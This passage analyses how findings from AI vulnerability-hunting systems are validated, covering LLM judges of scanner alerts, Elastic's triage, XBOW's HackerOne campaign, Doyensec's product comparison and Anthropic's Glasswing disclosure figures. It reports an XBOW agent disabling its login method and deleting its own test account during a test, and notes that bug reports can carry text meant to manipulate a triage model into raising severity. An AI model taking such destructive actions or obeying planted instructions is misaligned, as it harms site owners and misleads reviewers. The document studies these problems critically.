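Dolan-Gavitt's example of the storage apps shows that a pass isn't always a vulnerability. The phrase in the title is therefore wrong if it means that every pass is a vulnerability, but defensible if it means that every pass met the validator's test, which is whether the secret came back or the browser ran the script.

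Evidence for the narrower meaning usually comes from a sample. For *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026), auditors reran by hand 100 attacks that its software had marked as successful, and confirmed all 100. The audit still can't rule out that about 3% of all passes were false, because at that rate a random sample of 100 would contain no false ones about 5% of the time (0.97<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.048).

A developer can also reduce false positives by making the test stricter, but a test that is too strict rejects real flaws. To prove that an attacker can read files from a server, a validator could require a single web request that returns the server's password file. It could instead require a program that fetches any file by name. That proof is harder to fake, but requiring it misses flaws that expose only certain files. Dolan-Gavitt presented this as a trade-off for the validator's designer to settle.

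### Language models as judges

Where no validator exists, a language model can read the evidence and judge the finding. Dolan-Gavitt concluded in 2025 that models couldn't yet be trusted to judge their own findings. He thought this might change, because Google and OpenAI had recently won mathematics olympiad gold medals with models that checked their own work.

In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) tested how well models judge alerts from conventional code scanners. They combined three models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek Chat) with three agent frameworks, which let a model open files and gather evidence over several steps. They also tried each model with a single prompt. The main test used 2,740 small Java programs, 1,415 with a planted flaw and 1,325 without. Together, four scanners had flagged 98.3% of the safe programs.

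The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4 with a framework called SWE-agent, reduced that to 6.3%. It also dismissed 22% of the real flaws on which it completed a run (314 of 1,411). It missed about 1% of database injections and fewer than 1% of cross-site scripting flaws, but 77% of weak encryption cases and 85% of weak hashing cases, often because it treated the alert as a matter of good practice.

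If the same error rates applied to the 110 alarms in the earlier example, the judge would leave about eight real flaws and six false alarms. Precision would rise from 9% to roughly 55%, but nobody would review the two real flaws the judge rejected.

Results on real projects varied more. On a sample of 50 alerts from Java projects, GPT-5 with the OpenHands framework caught 93.3% of the false alarms but discarded two-thirds of the real flaws. DeepSeek with the same framework discarded none of the real flaws but caught only 39% of the false alarms. On 50 alerts from C and C++ projects, Claude with SWE-agent caught 21 of 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissed only one of 28 correct alerts. Some of those alerts concerned things like unused variables, so this was partly a test of reading code rather than of judging security.

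Much of the accuracy came from letting the model explore the code. When Xiong and Zhang stopped the C and C++ judge from opening other files, its accuracy fell from 96% to 44%. Putting all the files that the successful agent had read into a single prompt barely helped. All these models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TitanCA*, describe a system that relies on such judgements throughout. Built by Singapore Management University and the country's government technology agency, it examines code as developers submit it, in four modules:

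- The matcher compares each changed function with a database of known vulnerable code, and a language model decides whether the resemblance is more than superficial. A confirmed match skips the other modules.
- The filter is a model trained to explain its verdict. It passes a function on only if its confidence that the function is vulnerable exceeds a set threshold.
- The inspector stages a mock trial. One model argues that the code is vulnerable, another defends it, a third summarises the exchange and a fourth gives the verdict.
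- The adapter learns from false positives in a particular organisation's code. The team doesn't use it for open-source projects.

By March 2026 TitanCA had analysed code from more than 127,000 repositories and found 203 flaws that the projects' developers confirmed and fixed, 118 of them with CVE numbers. Its overall precision can't be calculated from these figures, because Zhang and colleagues don't report how many candidates were discarded. They do report that the filter's confidence threshold cut the share of safe functions wrongly flagged from 28% to 20% while keeping over 77% of the vulnerable ones. If one function in 11 were vulnerable, about 28% of the functions flagged at those rates would be vulnerable, and the mock trial or a person would have to remove the rest.

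Some teams use different models to find and to check flaws, hoping the models will make different mistakes. Cloudflare recommends this, and Techzine reported that Mozilla has a second model evaluate the first one's results before security researchers start on them. But different tools can still make the same mistake. In Xiong and Zhang's main test, three of the four conventional scanners raised the same false alarm on more than 700 programs.

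### Automated triage by recipients

Companies that receive vulnerability reports have also begun to use models to judge them. Elastic, which makes search and monitoring software, received over 1,390 reports through HackerOne in the first half of 2026, compared with 600 to 850 in a typical full year. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, published in August 2026, describes how the company handles them. HackerOne's own AI screens the reports first. Claude then assesses each remaining report in eight stages, and a separate review reaches its own conclusion before taking the first analysis into account. If the analysis recommends it, the system tries to reproduce the flaw on a temporary machine. Processing a typical report costs about $2. An engineer makes the final decision.

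The system agreed with Elastic's engineers on 85% of 764 past reports with known outcomes. How good that is depends on how many of those reports the engineers had rejected. If they had rejected 85%, a program that rejected everything would have done equally well. Precision is more informative. On a sample of 300 reports, it rose from 52% to 68% over five rounds of adjustment, so the engineers had rejected about a third of the reports that the final version would have accepted. Elastic had used the same sample to write the system's rules, which probably inflated the result.

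Elastic found that both people and its AI system made wrong decisions most often because they accepted the report's own description of the problem. Early versions of the system did so in over 30% of analyses. Running the reported attack corrects some of these errors. It confirms only about half of the reports on which Elastic tries it, and the others often involve an outdated version or turn out to be expected behaviour. A report can also contain text written to manipulate the model, such as an instruction to raise the severity, so Elastic doesn't let the model reply to researchers or access the HackerOne credentials.

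HackenProof, another bug bounty platform, says that it triages 70% of submissions with no human involved. That figure doesn't show how many of the decisions were right or how many were rejections. Elastic's system rejects roughly 70% of reports before trying to reproduce them, but an engineer there can overrule it.

### Threat model, scope, novelty and severity

Much of the remaining checking depends on information that isn't in the code. Several of Elastic's features fetch data from other servers by design, so Elastic had to write a rule that triggering such a request is a flaw only if the request bypasses a restriction or comes from a user who shouldn't be able to make it. In *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, Nitu makes a similar point about triage at the software company Splunk: a general-purpose model can summarise a report but can't judge it reliably until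 somebody teaches it the product.

Software can more easily check whether a report is in scope when the recipient has published its rules, such as which versions it still supports. If an earlier report is private, a better model doesn't help an outside finder judge whether the vulnerability is new. Severity depends partly on who can realistically carry out the attack and what access they already have.

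Models are improving at the parts that depend on reasoning. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, from March 2026, reported that the company's security agent had cut findings with exaggerated severity by more than 90% during testing, and false positives by more than half. It didn't give the starting rates, so the number of remaining errors is unclear. When FuzzAgent's developers gave a newer model 20 false candidates that the old one had accepted, it rejected 14. But they didn't include real bugs in that test, so a model that had become more likely to reject any candidate, real or false, would also have scored well.

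In the more recent Active Directory tests of October 2026, the run using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with the voting and validators in place produced only one false positive, in which the model misjudged the scope of a permission. However, the network was built to contain flaws, so nobody had to ask whether its owner meant to allow the behaviour.

People outside a project find that question hard too. FuzzAgent's developers reviewed and accepted six further candidates, then withdrew them after hearing from the maintainers. After submitting 112 reports on Firefox, Anthropic said it could always have missed something about the code that made a finding false, and thanked Mozilla for explaining which test cases it cared about. Maintainers can also be wrong. Shakevsky and colleagues note that projects sometimes dismiss a flaw as out of scope while attackers are exploiting it.

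## A leaderboard result examined: XBOW on HackerOne

XBOW took its AI system to HackerOne because companies there check reports about their own products. The campaign led to the best-known claim that an AI system had outdone human bug hunters, and XBOW published enough figures for outsiders to check much of that claim.

### From eleventh place to first

XBOW sells *penetration tests*, authorised attacks that look for weaknesses in a customer's systems. Its founder, Oege de Moor, previously led GitHub Next, GitHub's research group. Before the campaign, the company had tested its system on hacking puzzles, 104 practice scenarios of its own, and open-source web applications whose code the system could read. On HackerOne, the system had to attack live websites from the outside.

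XBOW ranked 11th in the US after 65 reports, 20 of them critical, according to *Welcome, Hackbots* (Prins). On 24 June 2025, the company announced that it had risen to first in the US and announced a $75 million funding round. In August, *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025) reported that the system had also come first globally for the second quarter. The company then stopped trying to climb the leaderboard, but said it would keep testing experimental features on HackerOne.

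### What people did

The June announcement called the system "fully autonomous" and said it "requires no human input". The announcement also described several jobs that people did or shared.

People decided what made a target worth attacking, and software then scored the targets automatically. HackerOne's programmes cover hundreds of thousands of possible targets, far more than a startup could afford to test. XBOW's engineers therefore built software that scored websites on signals such as their login forms, firewalls and underlying technology. Other software compared pages and screenshots to find near-identical copies of the same site.

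XBOW's work on HackerOne also involved reading each programme's rules. Language models did part of this, with "some manual curation". The models made mistakes, and one programme that banned automatic scanners removed XBOW. Reviewing the reports before submission couldn't have prevented the removal, because the scanning itself broke the rule.

After the system found a flaw and a validator passed it, XBOW's security team reviewed the finding before submission. De Moor gave a similar account in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* He said that people were involved mainly at the start, to guide and prompt the system, and at the end, to validate what it found. In between, somebody gave it a web address and perhaps a login, and it returned working attacks. Engineers also improved the system between runs, and if a task took more than 100 attempts, they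 took that as a sign that the model needed adjusting.

"Fully automated" fairly describes the step from a web address to a working attack, if de Moor's account is right, but it doesn't describe the whole campaign.

The programmes' staff also helped. Waisman wrote that feedback from HackerOne pushed the company to make the system more accurate and reduce false positives. The system kept changing during the campaign, so its overall results combine those of earlier and later versions.

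### HackerOne's rule on automated tools

XBOW said its team reviewed the findings to comply with HackerOne's policy. HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* says that hackbots, its name for AI hacking tools, "must not operate in a fully autonomous manner", and it requires human experts to investigate, validate and confirm every potential vulnerability before submitting it.

HackerOne had this rule well before XBOW reached first place. Prins announced it when XBOW was still 11th, in almost the same words as the current code, except that he said hackbots must not operate fully autonomously "yet". Anyone who submits large numbers of low-quality or unverified reports gets a final warning for the first offence, a 12-month ban for the second and a permanent ban for the third.

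XBOW therefore couldn't have skipped the review even if its system had made no mistakes. But reviewers who followed the rule had to hold back anything they couldn't confirm, so their work could have improved the results a lot.

### What happened to the reports

XBOW said it had submitted "nearly 1,060 vulnerabilities" and gave these outcomes as of June 2025:

| Outcome | Reports | Share | What XBOW said about them |
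|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 12.5% | |
| Triaged | 303 | 29.0% | Mostly from VDPs that acknowledged the flaw but didn't go on to fix it |
| New | 33 | 3.2% | |
| Pending program review | 125 | 12.0% | |
| Duplicate | 208 | 19.9% | |
| Informative | 209 | 20.0% | Many came from programmes that exclude certain kinds of flaw |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3.4% | XBOW's team closed most of these itself |
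| **Total** | **1,044** | **100%** | |

The outcomes add up to 1,044, and XBOW doesn't explain the gap of up to 16 reports. The programme had yet to decide on 158 reports (33 new and 125 pending), which leaves 886 with a decision.

How successful the campaign looks depends on which reports count as successes and what total they are divided by:

| What counts as a success | Successes | Out of | Success rate |
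|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved, triaged or duplicate | 641 | 886 decided | 72% |
| Resolved or triaged | 433 | 886 decided | 49% |
| Resolved | 130 | about 1,060 submitted | 12% |

Lbath and colleagues use the 72% figure, which they describe as the genuine share of "closed" reports, although the 303 triaged reports were still open, awaiting repair. This figure is the best of the three for estimating how often the submitted reports described real flaws, but it assumes that every duplicate repeated a real flaw.

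The 49% figure counts every duplicate as a failure. That makes sense for a programme that wants to know how often XBOW reported something new, but it understates how often the system was right. Excluding duplicates gives 64% (433 of 678).

The 12% figure is the share of reports that had led to a completed fix by June 2025. A correct report lowers this percentage if the programme is slow to fix the flaw or never fixes it.

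Of the undecided reports, HackerOne's analysts had already validated the 125 that were pending program review. If all of those were real, the 72% would rise to 76% (766 of 1,011).

XBOW also says in its announcement that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners" as a real security issue, which is inconsistent with all of these figures. By the company's own count, programmes had accepted at most 433 of the 1,044 reports, or 41%. The announcement also says that XBOW reported "thousands" of validated vulnerabilities. The company may have been counting findings it didn't send to HackerOne, but it doesn't say so.

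XBOW reported that programme owners had rated its submissions from the previous 90 days as 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. That is 885 reports, but programmes had accepted or marked as duplicates only 641 reports in the whole campaign. At least 244 of the rated reports must therefore have been undecided, informative or not applicable, and some of the 54 critical ratings may belong to reports that no programme accepted.

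Results also varied widely between programmes. In a Hacker News discussion started by the user summarity, a commenter reported that 22 of XBOW's 24 closed reports to Walt Disney were valid, but only 3 of 43 to AT&T. Another commenter pointed out that AT&T's rules exclude far more than Disney's. A system equally good at finding flaws in both programmes could still get very different results, so the 72% depends partly on which programmes XBOW chose.

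### Criticisms and XBOW's replies

Critics pointed out that a high rank doesn't mean a high income. *be skeptical of milestone announcements by young ai startups*, an early 2026 essay by a former security researcher building a company in the same field, put XBOW's HackerOne earnings at under $40,000 since February 2024. That is less than $93 for each of the 433 reports accepted by June 2025, and any reports accepted later would lower the average. The researcher acknowledged that XBOW had never claimed to lead in earnings. De Moor told CyberScoop that the bounties so far came to less than the cost of running the system.

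The average is low partly because many reports went to programmes that pay nothing. The essay said most did, and XBOW's own figures support this, since most of the 303 triaged reports came from VDPs. Unpaid programmes also tend to attract fewer professional bug hunters, so they may have more easy flaws left to find. The flaws are real, and fixing them helps the companies' users, but the rank doesn't show that XBOW beat the best human hackers on the same targets.

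Other critics thought the flaws were too simple. Security specialist Amélie Koran called them "surface material". Prins told CyberScoop that such tools excel at finding many flaws but not yet at finding those with business impact, because AI systems struggle to understand what a company's workflow should allow. According to the essay, a colleague who read the leaderboard attributed about 90% of XBOW's score to cross-site scripting.

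De Moor denied that the flaws were simple and promised to publish more complex examples. On Hacker News, Dolan-Gavitt agreed that a lot of them were cross-site scripting, but said this was mainly because that flaw is so common. He added that many of the others were critical, including some that let an attacker run code on a server.

The criticism and the reply are compatible. About a third of the rated reports were high or critical, and the rest were medium or low. HackerOne also found that AI tools did best on flaws with predictable behaviour, such as cross-site scripting. Casey Ellis, founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, similarly noted that software can easily confirm such flaws. XBOW had concentrated on particular kinds of flaw, so its results are weak evidence of how well the system would find others.

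XBOW blamed programme rules for many of the informative reports. Some programmes refused flaws in other companies' products, even when those products ran on the programme's own website. Some excluded *cache poisoning*, in which an attacker gets a website to store a harmful page and serve it to other visitors. The flaws may have been real, but if a programme had published its exclusions, a reviewer could have caught the report before submission. XBOW's reviewers either missed some of these rules or thought the flaws were worth reporting anyway.

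### The number that is missing

XBOW hasn't published how many findings its staff rejected before submission, how many they repaired or how many they withdrew afterwards. It does say that its team closed most of the 36 "not applicable" reports, which means the team withdrew at least 19 reports that had passed the company's own review.

A commenter in the Hacker News thread asked how many findings the team had to review to get about 1,000 submissions, and what share turned out to be real. Dolan-Gavitt replied to several other comments in the thread's first three days but gave neither number. He said every report came with an executable proof.

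"Fully automated" suggests that staff didn't build missing proofs, but they may still have corrected explanations or severity ratings before sending the reports. According to the 2026 essay, the researchers were at best only checking whether each flaw was real, and at worst picking out the most interesting ones.

De Moor told CyberScoop that the false-positive rate was between 0 and 10%, depending on the type of flaw. The article doesn't say whether he meant findings before or after the staff review, or whether he counted a working attack on something outside a programme's scope as a false positive. If he didn't, a rate below 10% could be consistent with programmes marking 28% of the decided reports as informative or not applicable.

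XBOW's staff reviewed findings regularly. The 885 severity ratings imply an average of about ten submissions a day over 90 days, and Waisman called reviewing new exploits each morning a privilege. The staff must have known what they rejected, at least at the time, so the company could probably have published a rough count of rejections.

### How XBOW described the campaign later

In March 2026, XBOW revisited the campaign in *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong* (Ziegler, 2026). Ziegler calls the 2025 reports "autonomous attacks" in the title and writes that the company's agents "submitted over 1,060 vulnerabilities on HackerOne". He also uses the phrase "No human in the loop". That may be accurate for the attacks, but it can't be for the submissions, because XBOW had said that its security team reviewed them first.

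Two months later, XBOW was more cautious about what a model could do by itself. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that XBOW found Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model with strong hacking skills, "good, but less powerful, at validating exploits". XBOW also said the model sometimes overstated the practical importance of its findings. XBOW was assessing the model alone, while its own product adds validators.

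### Doyensec's comparison of XBOW and Aikido

In May 2026 the security consultancy Doyensec published *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms*, a test of XBOW's product against one from a competitor, Aikido. Carettoni and Trummer write that they wanted to compare the products' true and false positives, and were also curious how much manual work was going on behind the scenes at XBOW.

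They started with a public list of about 1,092 open-source applications that people can run on their own servers, and used a script to narrow it to 442. They picked two of these at random: Fider, which collects customer feedback, and Photoview, a photo gallery. They bought a $4,000 test of each application from each company. A Doyensec researcher checked every finding by reading the code and, where possible, running the attack, and a colleague reviewed the result.

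| | Aikido | XBOW |
|---|---|---|
| Real findings in Fider | 17 of 19 | 24 of 25 |
| Real findings in Photoview | 32 of 32 | 7 of 7 |
| Real findings in both | 49 of 51 (96%) | 31 of 32 (97%) |
| Real findings with some impact | 41 of 51 (80%) | 23 of 32 (72%) |
| Severity rated correctly, among real findings | 34 of 49 (69%) | 21 of 31 (68%) |

Doyensec counted a finding as real even if it had no practical impact, and labelled such findings "informational". The fourth row excludes them, which reverses the order of the two products on precision. Neither ordering is strong evidence that one product is more precise, since Aikido had only two false positives and XBOW one. Carettoni and Trummer also found that seven of XBOW's findings in Fider had the same underlying cause, so the number of findings overstates the number of separate problems.

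The 97% doesn't show that XBOW had improved from 72% since the HackerOne campaign, because Doyensec had no earlier reports or programme rules to check findings against and so couldn't reject any as duplicates or out of scope. The 72% in the table matches the HackerOne figure by coincidence. Both of Doyensec's precision figures are for the findings the companies delivered, after any checking by their staff.

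Aikido paid for the study and had some say in the limits of the test. Doyensec says that Aikido took no part in collecting or presenting the results, and the random choice of applications is a good safeguard. But Aikido had the right to decide whether Doyensec could publish the whole study, so the public might never have seen it if Aikido had done badly.

Aikido's own summary differs from the study in two places. It says XBOW tests "with no code context", but Carettoni and Trummer describe uploading source code to XBOW's platform. It also says the products had only three findings in common across both applications, but the study lists seven, three for Fider and four for Photoview. XBOW was at a disadvantage in one respect, because its product could use only one account per test, which makes it harder to find flaws that let one user see another's data.

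The study also gives a rare measurement of review time. Checking a Fider finding took about 18 minutes on average for either product, and preparing the disclosure reports for the two projects took another two working days. At 18 minutes each, checking the 1,060 reports XBOW sent to HackerOne would have taken about 320 hours, plus time for any findings its staff rejected.

People also had to intervene during one of the tests. AWS's *XBOW Lightspeed*, a sales listing for the product that Doyensec tested, says that an autonomous agent conducts the test "end-to-end". The Photoview test ran without interruption, but in the Fider test the agent switched off the login method it was using and later deleted its own test account. Doyensec had to block parts of the site to stop this from happening again. Fider's server also became unresponsive twice, so Doyensec moved it to a larger machine and deleted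 more than 4,000 database entries.

Carettoni and Trummer noticed no human involvement in Aikido's tests after setup, and its reports arrived as soon as the scans finished. XBOW's Photoview report arrived on the day that test ended, but its Fider report took another five days. The list of findings in the Fider report had five more entries than the written summary. The extra findings could have come from a counting error or from changes made after the scan, and Doyensec couldn't tell whether a person or the AI had added them.

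## An open-source campaign examined: Anthropic's disclosure record

XBOW never said how many findings its staff rejected. Anthropic publishes that number for a much larger campaign, along with counts for most of the steps between the model's first guess and the maintainer's fix.

The campaign is part of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026 to let selected organisations search their software with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it hadn't released to the public. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Outsiders can't check that total, because a partner can fix a flaw in its own product without announcing it. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that they can measure only the open-source part of the project. Anthropic searches that part itself, and had scanned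 more than 1,000 open-source projects by May.

### Two routes to a maintainer

A candidate can reach a maintainer in two ways.

On the first route, Anthropic passes a suspected flaw to one of six outside security firms, which tries to reproduce it, decides whether it is real, rates its severity and writes the report. The firms discard false findings. In May, Anthropic said these reviews also included a check for an existing fix. Anthropic engaged the firms and compiles the totals.

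The second route is direct disclosure, in which maintainers receive the model's reports without human review. Since 8 October, they have been able to sign up for this as a regular service, through a free scanner described in Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026). Anthropic recommends it for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

### The counts at each step

Anthropic (2026) gave the counts for 2 November on its public dashboard. The earlier figures come from the 22 May version (Anthropic, 2026), which covered only Mythos Preview. The later version includes other Claude models.

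| Step | 22 May | 2 November | Share on 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by the firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported after the firms' review | 467 | 1,862 | 31% of those confirmed |
| Reported directly | 1,129 | 3,225 | 8% of candidates |
| All reports | 1,596 | 5,087 | 13% of candidates |
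| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 1,451 | 3,635 | 71% of reports |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 12% of reports |

By November the firms had rejected 367 of the 6,376 candidates they had reviewed, or 5.8%. That rate is low, but it covers only the 17% of candidates that the firms had reviewed.

The firms kept up with the model over the summer and then fell far behind. Between 22 May and 26 August, the number of candidates rose by 3,134 and the number reviewed by 3,108. By 2 November, candidates had risen by another 11,813 and reviews by only 1,368. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said that the company's human capacity to validate findings was the bottleneck. At the summer or autumn pace, the firms would need roughly three to four years to review the remaining 31,590 candidates, even if Claude found nothing new.

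Delays also occur after review. The firms had confirmed 4,147 more findings than Anthropic had reported by that route. Some of these were probably duplicates or already fixed, but Anthropic also says many confirmed bugs are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

In its dashboard summary, Anthropic says it has "disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities". Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, noted that in the May version "disclosed" meant reported to maintainers, not made public. "Vulnerabilities" is also too strong, because Anthropic warns on the dashboard that the 3,225 direct reports may contain false positives. It would be accurate to say that Anthropic sent 5,087 reports and that outside firms confirmed the findings in 1,862 of them.

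### Most reports skipped the outside check

Direct reports made up 63% of the total in November and 71% in May. Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, says that every report "generally reflects a finding that a human security researcher has reviewed and confirmed". That doesn't describe the campaign, because Anthropic called the direct reports "unvetted" in May, even if somebody there had glanced at them.

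Anthropic can reasonably defend many of these reports because the maintainers asked for them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), the company said in October that it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who requested bulk submissions.

But it isn't clear that every maintainer who received direct reports had asked for them. In May, the dashboard's label for these reports included the words "at their request", and the text gave such requests as the reason for sending them. The November label omits those words, and the text says direct disclosure "also happens" when maintainers request it. The "also" suggests that Anthropic sends some unreviewed findings without a request, though Anthropic doesn't say how many.

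The direct reports were also less serious on average, at least in May. Claude had rated only 175 of the 1,129 as high or critical, and those ratings rested on its judgement alone. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 such flaws in all, so about a third of them had not gone through the firms, compared with 71% of all reports.

### Duplicates and "won't fix" cases count as true positives

Anthropic calls the 94.2% its "true positive rate". In the terms used here, it is the precision of the reviewed candidates before the firms discarded any. A candidate counts as a true positive if a firm decides the bug is real, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, perhaps because the faulty code is rarely reachable or the attack falls outside the project's threat model.

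Anthropic says it relies on the firms to report how many bugs they have confirmed, and learns what a maintainer thinks only after sending the report. It acknowledges that a finding may be wrongly marked as real or false. It calls the number of true positives only "one proxy for impact" and considers the number of patches more reliable, though patches take longer to appear.

Counting duplicates makes sense for a measure of precision, but counting "won't fix" cases is harder to defend. A firm could confirm a bug that only a trusted administrator can trigger, the maintainer could correctly reject it, and Anthropic would still count it as a true positive.

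The delay explains why Anthropic can't include the maintainers' decisions at first, but not why it doesn't publish a second rate later. By November, maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports. These count as "acknowledged" even if the maintainers rejected them.

The rate has also changed in a way that new reviews alone can't explain. EconoTimes reports that 5,008 findings had been reviewed and 4,576 confirmed as of 26 August, or 91.4%. By 2 November the number reviewed had risen by 1,368 and the number confirmed by 1,433. Even if the firms had confirmed every new candidate, the number confirmed would have risen by only 1,368. The number of reviewed findings that weren't confirmed fell from 432 to 367.

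Perhaps the firms reversed some earlier rejections, or Anthropic removed some rejected findings from the count. Either could be legitimate, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists no such revision among the changes between updates, so the rise from 91.4% to 94.2% isn't good evidence that the model became more accurate.

### The projection of nearly 3,900 serious flaws

In May, Anthropic used a sample of reviewed findings to estimate how many serious flaws Claude had found. Claude had rated 6,202 of the 23,019 candidates as high or critical severity. The firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of those. They judged 1,587 to be real (90.6%) and agreed that 1,094 were high or critical (62.4%). Applying the second percentage to all 6,202 gives 3,873, which Anthropic rounded to "nearly 3,900".

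This estimate assumes that the 1,752 reviewed findings are typical of the rest. If reviewers had picked them at random, chance alone would rarely move the result by more than about 120 in either direction. But Anthropic doesn't say that the choice was random, and it says it prioritises critical and high-severity findings for reporting. Reviewers may have started with the findings that looked most dangerous or were easiest to reproduce. If only 31% of the other 4,450 were serious, half the rate among those reviewed, the total would be about 2,500.

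The projection could also be too low because it leaves out the 16,817 candidates that Claude rated medium or low, and reviewers sometimes raise such ratings.

The projection also uses Anthropic's definition of a true positive, so it may include duplicates and flaws that maintainers won't fix. Anthropic wrote that the model was on track to have surfaced nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, which a reader could easily take to mean that many separate, previously unknown flaws. A fair description would be "nearly 3,900 findings that outside reviewers would probably rate as serious."

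### Claude, the firms and the maintainers disagree about severity

The May sample already showed that Claude rated too many findings as serious by the firms' standards. Of the 1,587 real flaws that Claude had rated high or critical, reviewers lowered 493, or 31%, to medium or below.

A table on the November dashboard seems to show much closer agreement. It covers 1,868 findings and reports that Claude and the firms gave the same rating in 88% of cases. Of the 1,430 findings that Claude rated high or critical, the firms kept 1,373 (96%) in one of those two groups.

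Some or all of the improvement may be due to which findings are in the table. The table includes only firm-reviewed findings on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, which lists those it has reported or plans to report. Since Anthropic prioritises serious flaws for reporting, a finding whose severity a firm lowered from high to low may never have reached the ledger, whereas the May sample included such findings.

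The table gives one measure of how much the firms corrected Claude's work. They changed its severity rating in 225 of the 1,868 cases, lowering 169 and raising 56. Most of the reductions were from critical to high. Of the 302 findings that Claude rated critical, the firms kept only 170 at that rating.

Maintainers disagreed with Claude much more. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has followed the campaign since its launch. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

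Anthropic says that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude doesn't have access to, so one maintainer may rate a flaw as critical and another as low. That would explain why individual ratings differ, but it doesn't by itself explain why Claude's were so much higher overall. Garrity suspected that the model had been given a generic prompt rather than one written by an expert in rating severity. Outsiders can't test that because the ledger leaves out the component scores, such as how much access an attacker needs, that normally go into a rating.

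Anthropic also says the firms tend to give lower ratings because they take each project's rules into account. In the November table, though, the firms rated 76% of findings high or critical, and Claude rated 77% that way. The maintainers rated a different set of findings, so the two comparisons don't prove that the firms are too generous, but a firm's "high" rating still isn't a safe substitute for a maintainer's.

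An inflated severity rating could also give a maintainer two weeks less under the deadlines that start in 2027. Under its policy, Anthropic would generally defer to a maintainer who disagrees with the rating, but maintainers can object only if they have had time to read the report.

### The hash ledger

Publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, so Anthropic publishes a *hash* instead, which is a code that a computer calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing even a comma gives a completely different one. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text.

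If Claude found the flaw in the image library from the earlier example, Anthropic would create a file containing the project's name, the location of the faulty code, the technical description, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the severity ratings so far and a hash of the proof of concept. Anthropic would then publish a hash of the whole file. Once the disclosure window closed, it would publish the file itself, and anyone could recalculate the hash and check that it matched.

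A match proves that Anthropic already had this exact text when the hash appeared. The company couldn't have read about the flaw elsewhere and claimed it afterwards, or quietly replaced Claude's original severity rating with a better one. If a firm later changes the rating, Anthropic shows the new one beside the original.

The hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real, that a person reviewed it or that Claude found it without help. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared. By September, Garrity had seen only two bulk updates, so outsiders could confirm when an entry became public but not when Anthropic first had the finding.

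According to one description, in Anthropic's *Disclosure ledger*, the company publishes a hash once an outside firm has validated the finding. That can't have been true of most entries in May. According to the dashboard at the time, the ledger listed every reported finding still inside its disclosure window, and 71% of the reports had not gone through an outside firm. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, also described 5,276 ledger entries as validated, although many had been reported directly, without going through a firm.

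The ledger doesn't cover rejected findings. The 367 candidates the firms rejected appear only as the difference between two totals on the dashboard, and an outsider can't use the hashes to check that number or the 94.2%.

Many confirmed findings also seem to be missing. Poireault counted 193 entries that Anthropic had yet to report, but the firms had confirmed 4,147 more findings than Anthropic had reported through them. Even if those 4,147 included every entry marked as withdrawn or duplicate, nearly 1,900 would still be unaccounted for, unless Anthropic sent some of them directly.

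### VulnCheck's criticisms

In September, Garrity pointed out that Anthropic had withdrawn 245 ledger entries while maintainers had fixed only 202 of the flaws. He questioned how those numbers could fit with a true-positive rate above 90%. He thought the ledger matched the results for curl, a data-transfer tool, where only one of five findings from Mythos proved to be a vulnerability.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. A low number of fixes doesn't mean that the reports were false, because a fix can take months. A withdrawal doesn't always mean a false positive either, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when the flaw was already known or when an edit to the text produces a new hash and a new entry. Until Anthropic reveals a finding, the ledger doesn't show why its entry was withdrawn.

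By November there were 419 withdrawn entries. In the worst case, every one was a false positive that a firm had wrongly confirmed and Anthropic had left in its count. The true-positive rate among reviewed findings would then fall from 94.2% to 87.7%.

Garrity's complaint about mismatched totals has held up better. In September the dashboard gave 421 patched findings and the ledger 202. The main ledger had 82 CVE numbers, but Anthropic's separate CVE list had 70. For GitHub advisories the numbers were 77 and 49. An earlier post, Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, had found that the ledger left out CVE-2026-4747, the only CVE that Anthropic had mentioned when it launched the project. (It was on the dashboard's list by November.)

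By November, the largest mismatch had grown to 629 patched findings on the dashboard and 217 in the ledger. Cornelißen compared the two and explained that the 629 includes every reported flaw for which the maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer replied, while the 217 includes only ledger entries with the status "fixed". Anthropic waits after a patch before publishing the full details, and it may update the status only then, which could explain the gap. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses 217 as the number of fixed flaws, which is probably too low.

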